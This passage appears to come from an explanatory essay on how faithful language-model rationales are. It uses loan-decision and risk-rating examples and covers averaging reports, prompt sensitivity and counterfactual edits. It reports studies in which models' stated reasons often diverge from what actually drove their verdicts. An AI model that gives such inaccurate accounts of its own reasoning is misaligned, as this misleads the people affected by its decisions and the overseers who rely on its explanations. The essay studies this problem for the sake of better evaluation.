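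GPT-4o is now an old model, and a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. The test conditions also favoured the reports, because the researchers asked about ten decisions for each character and averaged the answers, whereas an applicant normally gets one rationale for one decision.

### Useful on average, unreliable one at a time

Averaging can make weak reports look much stronger. If each of n reports has a correlation r with the true weights, and any two reports have a correlation c with each other, the correlation of their average with the true weights is:

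r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

Suppose a single report has a correlation of 0.30 with what drove the verdict (r), and two reports have a correlation of 0.20 with each other (c). A single report is then a poor guide to the driver, and two reports often disagree, but the average of ten has a correlation of 0.57 with the driver. If c is 0.80, the average only reaches 0.33, because the reports share most of their errors. This may be why Freedman and Toni found that the attribute a model named most often across 12 runs was no better a guide to the driver than a single answer.

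Pawar and colleagues' results show a similar contrast between groups of responses and individual ones. They ranked the 18 client facts by how often the models cited them and by their average necessity scores, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.903. Within a single response, the correlation between the order of the cited facts and their scores was 0.349. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all 18 facts and the second only three. But a bank would learn much more about how the model recommends advisers in general from a list of the most frequently cited facts than a client would learn about their own recommendation from one rationale.

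Even collecting many rationales can fail, because it wouldn't correct a preference that most of them share. In the risk ratings, the models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings.

Predictive value can also stay the same when the reasons change completely. Suppose an observer has to predict the model's verdict on 100 applicants who resemble the original one. Half differ from the original in their missed payments and half in their time in the job. Without a rationale, the observer gets 36 of each 50 right. A rationale that cites the missed payments raises the score on the first group to 45 and doesn't help with the second. A rationale that cites the time in the job raises the score by the same amount, but only on the second group. Each rationale raises the total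 from 72 to 81, a gain of 9 out of a possible 28, or 32%, although the two cite no factor in common. The similar gains in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are therefore compatible with a large excess shift.

### The objection from prompt sensitivity

The separating test assumes that if the verdict flips when the lender edits a fact, the fact caused the flip. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that tests of this kind don't account for how sensitive language models are to their prompts. Spacing, capitals or a missing comma can change a model's answer. Changing "missed two payments" to "missed no payments" alters the wording as well as the applicant's record, and the verdict may flip because of the wording. They also point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that an application with facts removed may look so unnatural that the model behaves unusually.

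Pawar and colleagues' data suggest that the objection matters in practice. In one check on the risk ratings, they replaced a risky passage with another from the same category of risk. This changed the rating in 31.1% of runs for the first-cited risk, compared with 70.6% when they substituted a different category. Some of the same-category changes may be reasonable, because two harmful requests can differ in how harmful they are, and a one-point change on the five-point scale was enough to count. But a researcher who saw only the 70.6% would overestimate how much the category of risk mattered.

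Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and call tests based on changed inputs unreliable for language models. They also argue that models have no access to the processes that produce their answers, which is hard to reconcile with Plunkett and colleagues' results. They propose judging explanations partly by whether people can act on them, but accept that acting on an unfaithful one isn't safe. For example, if the loan applicant's rationale cites the short time in the job, but the job's necessity score is 1 in 10, waiting a year to reapply probably wouldn't help.

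More specifically, they recommend measuring prompt sensitivity as a separate source of variation. For each fact, the lender can add a harmless edit, one that changes the wording but not the record. Suppose "missed no payments" flips seven of ten verdicts, while the harmless edit "failed to make two payments" flips three. The difference, four in ten, is a better estimate of how much the missed payments matter than the original seven, and the lender can compare that difference between wordings A and B.
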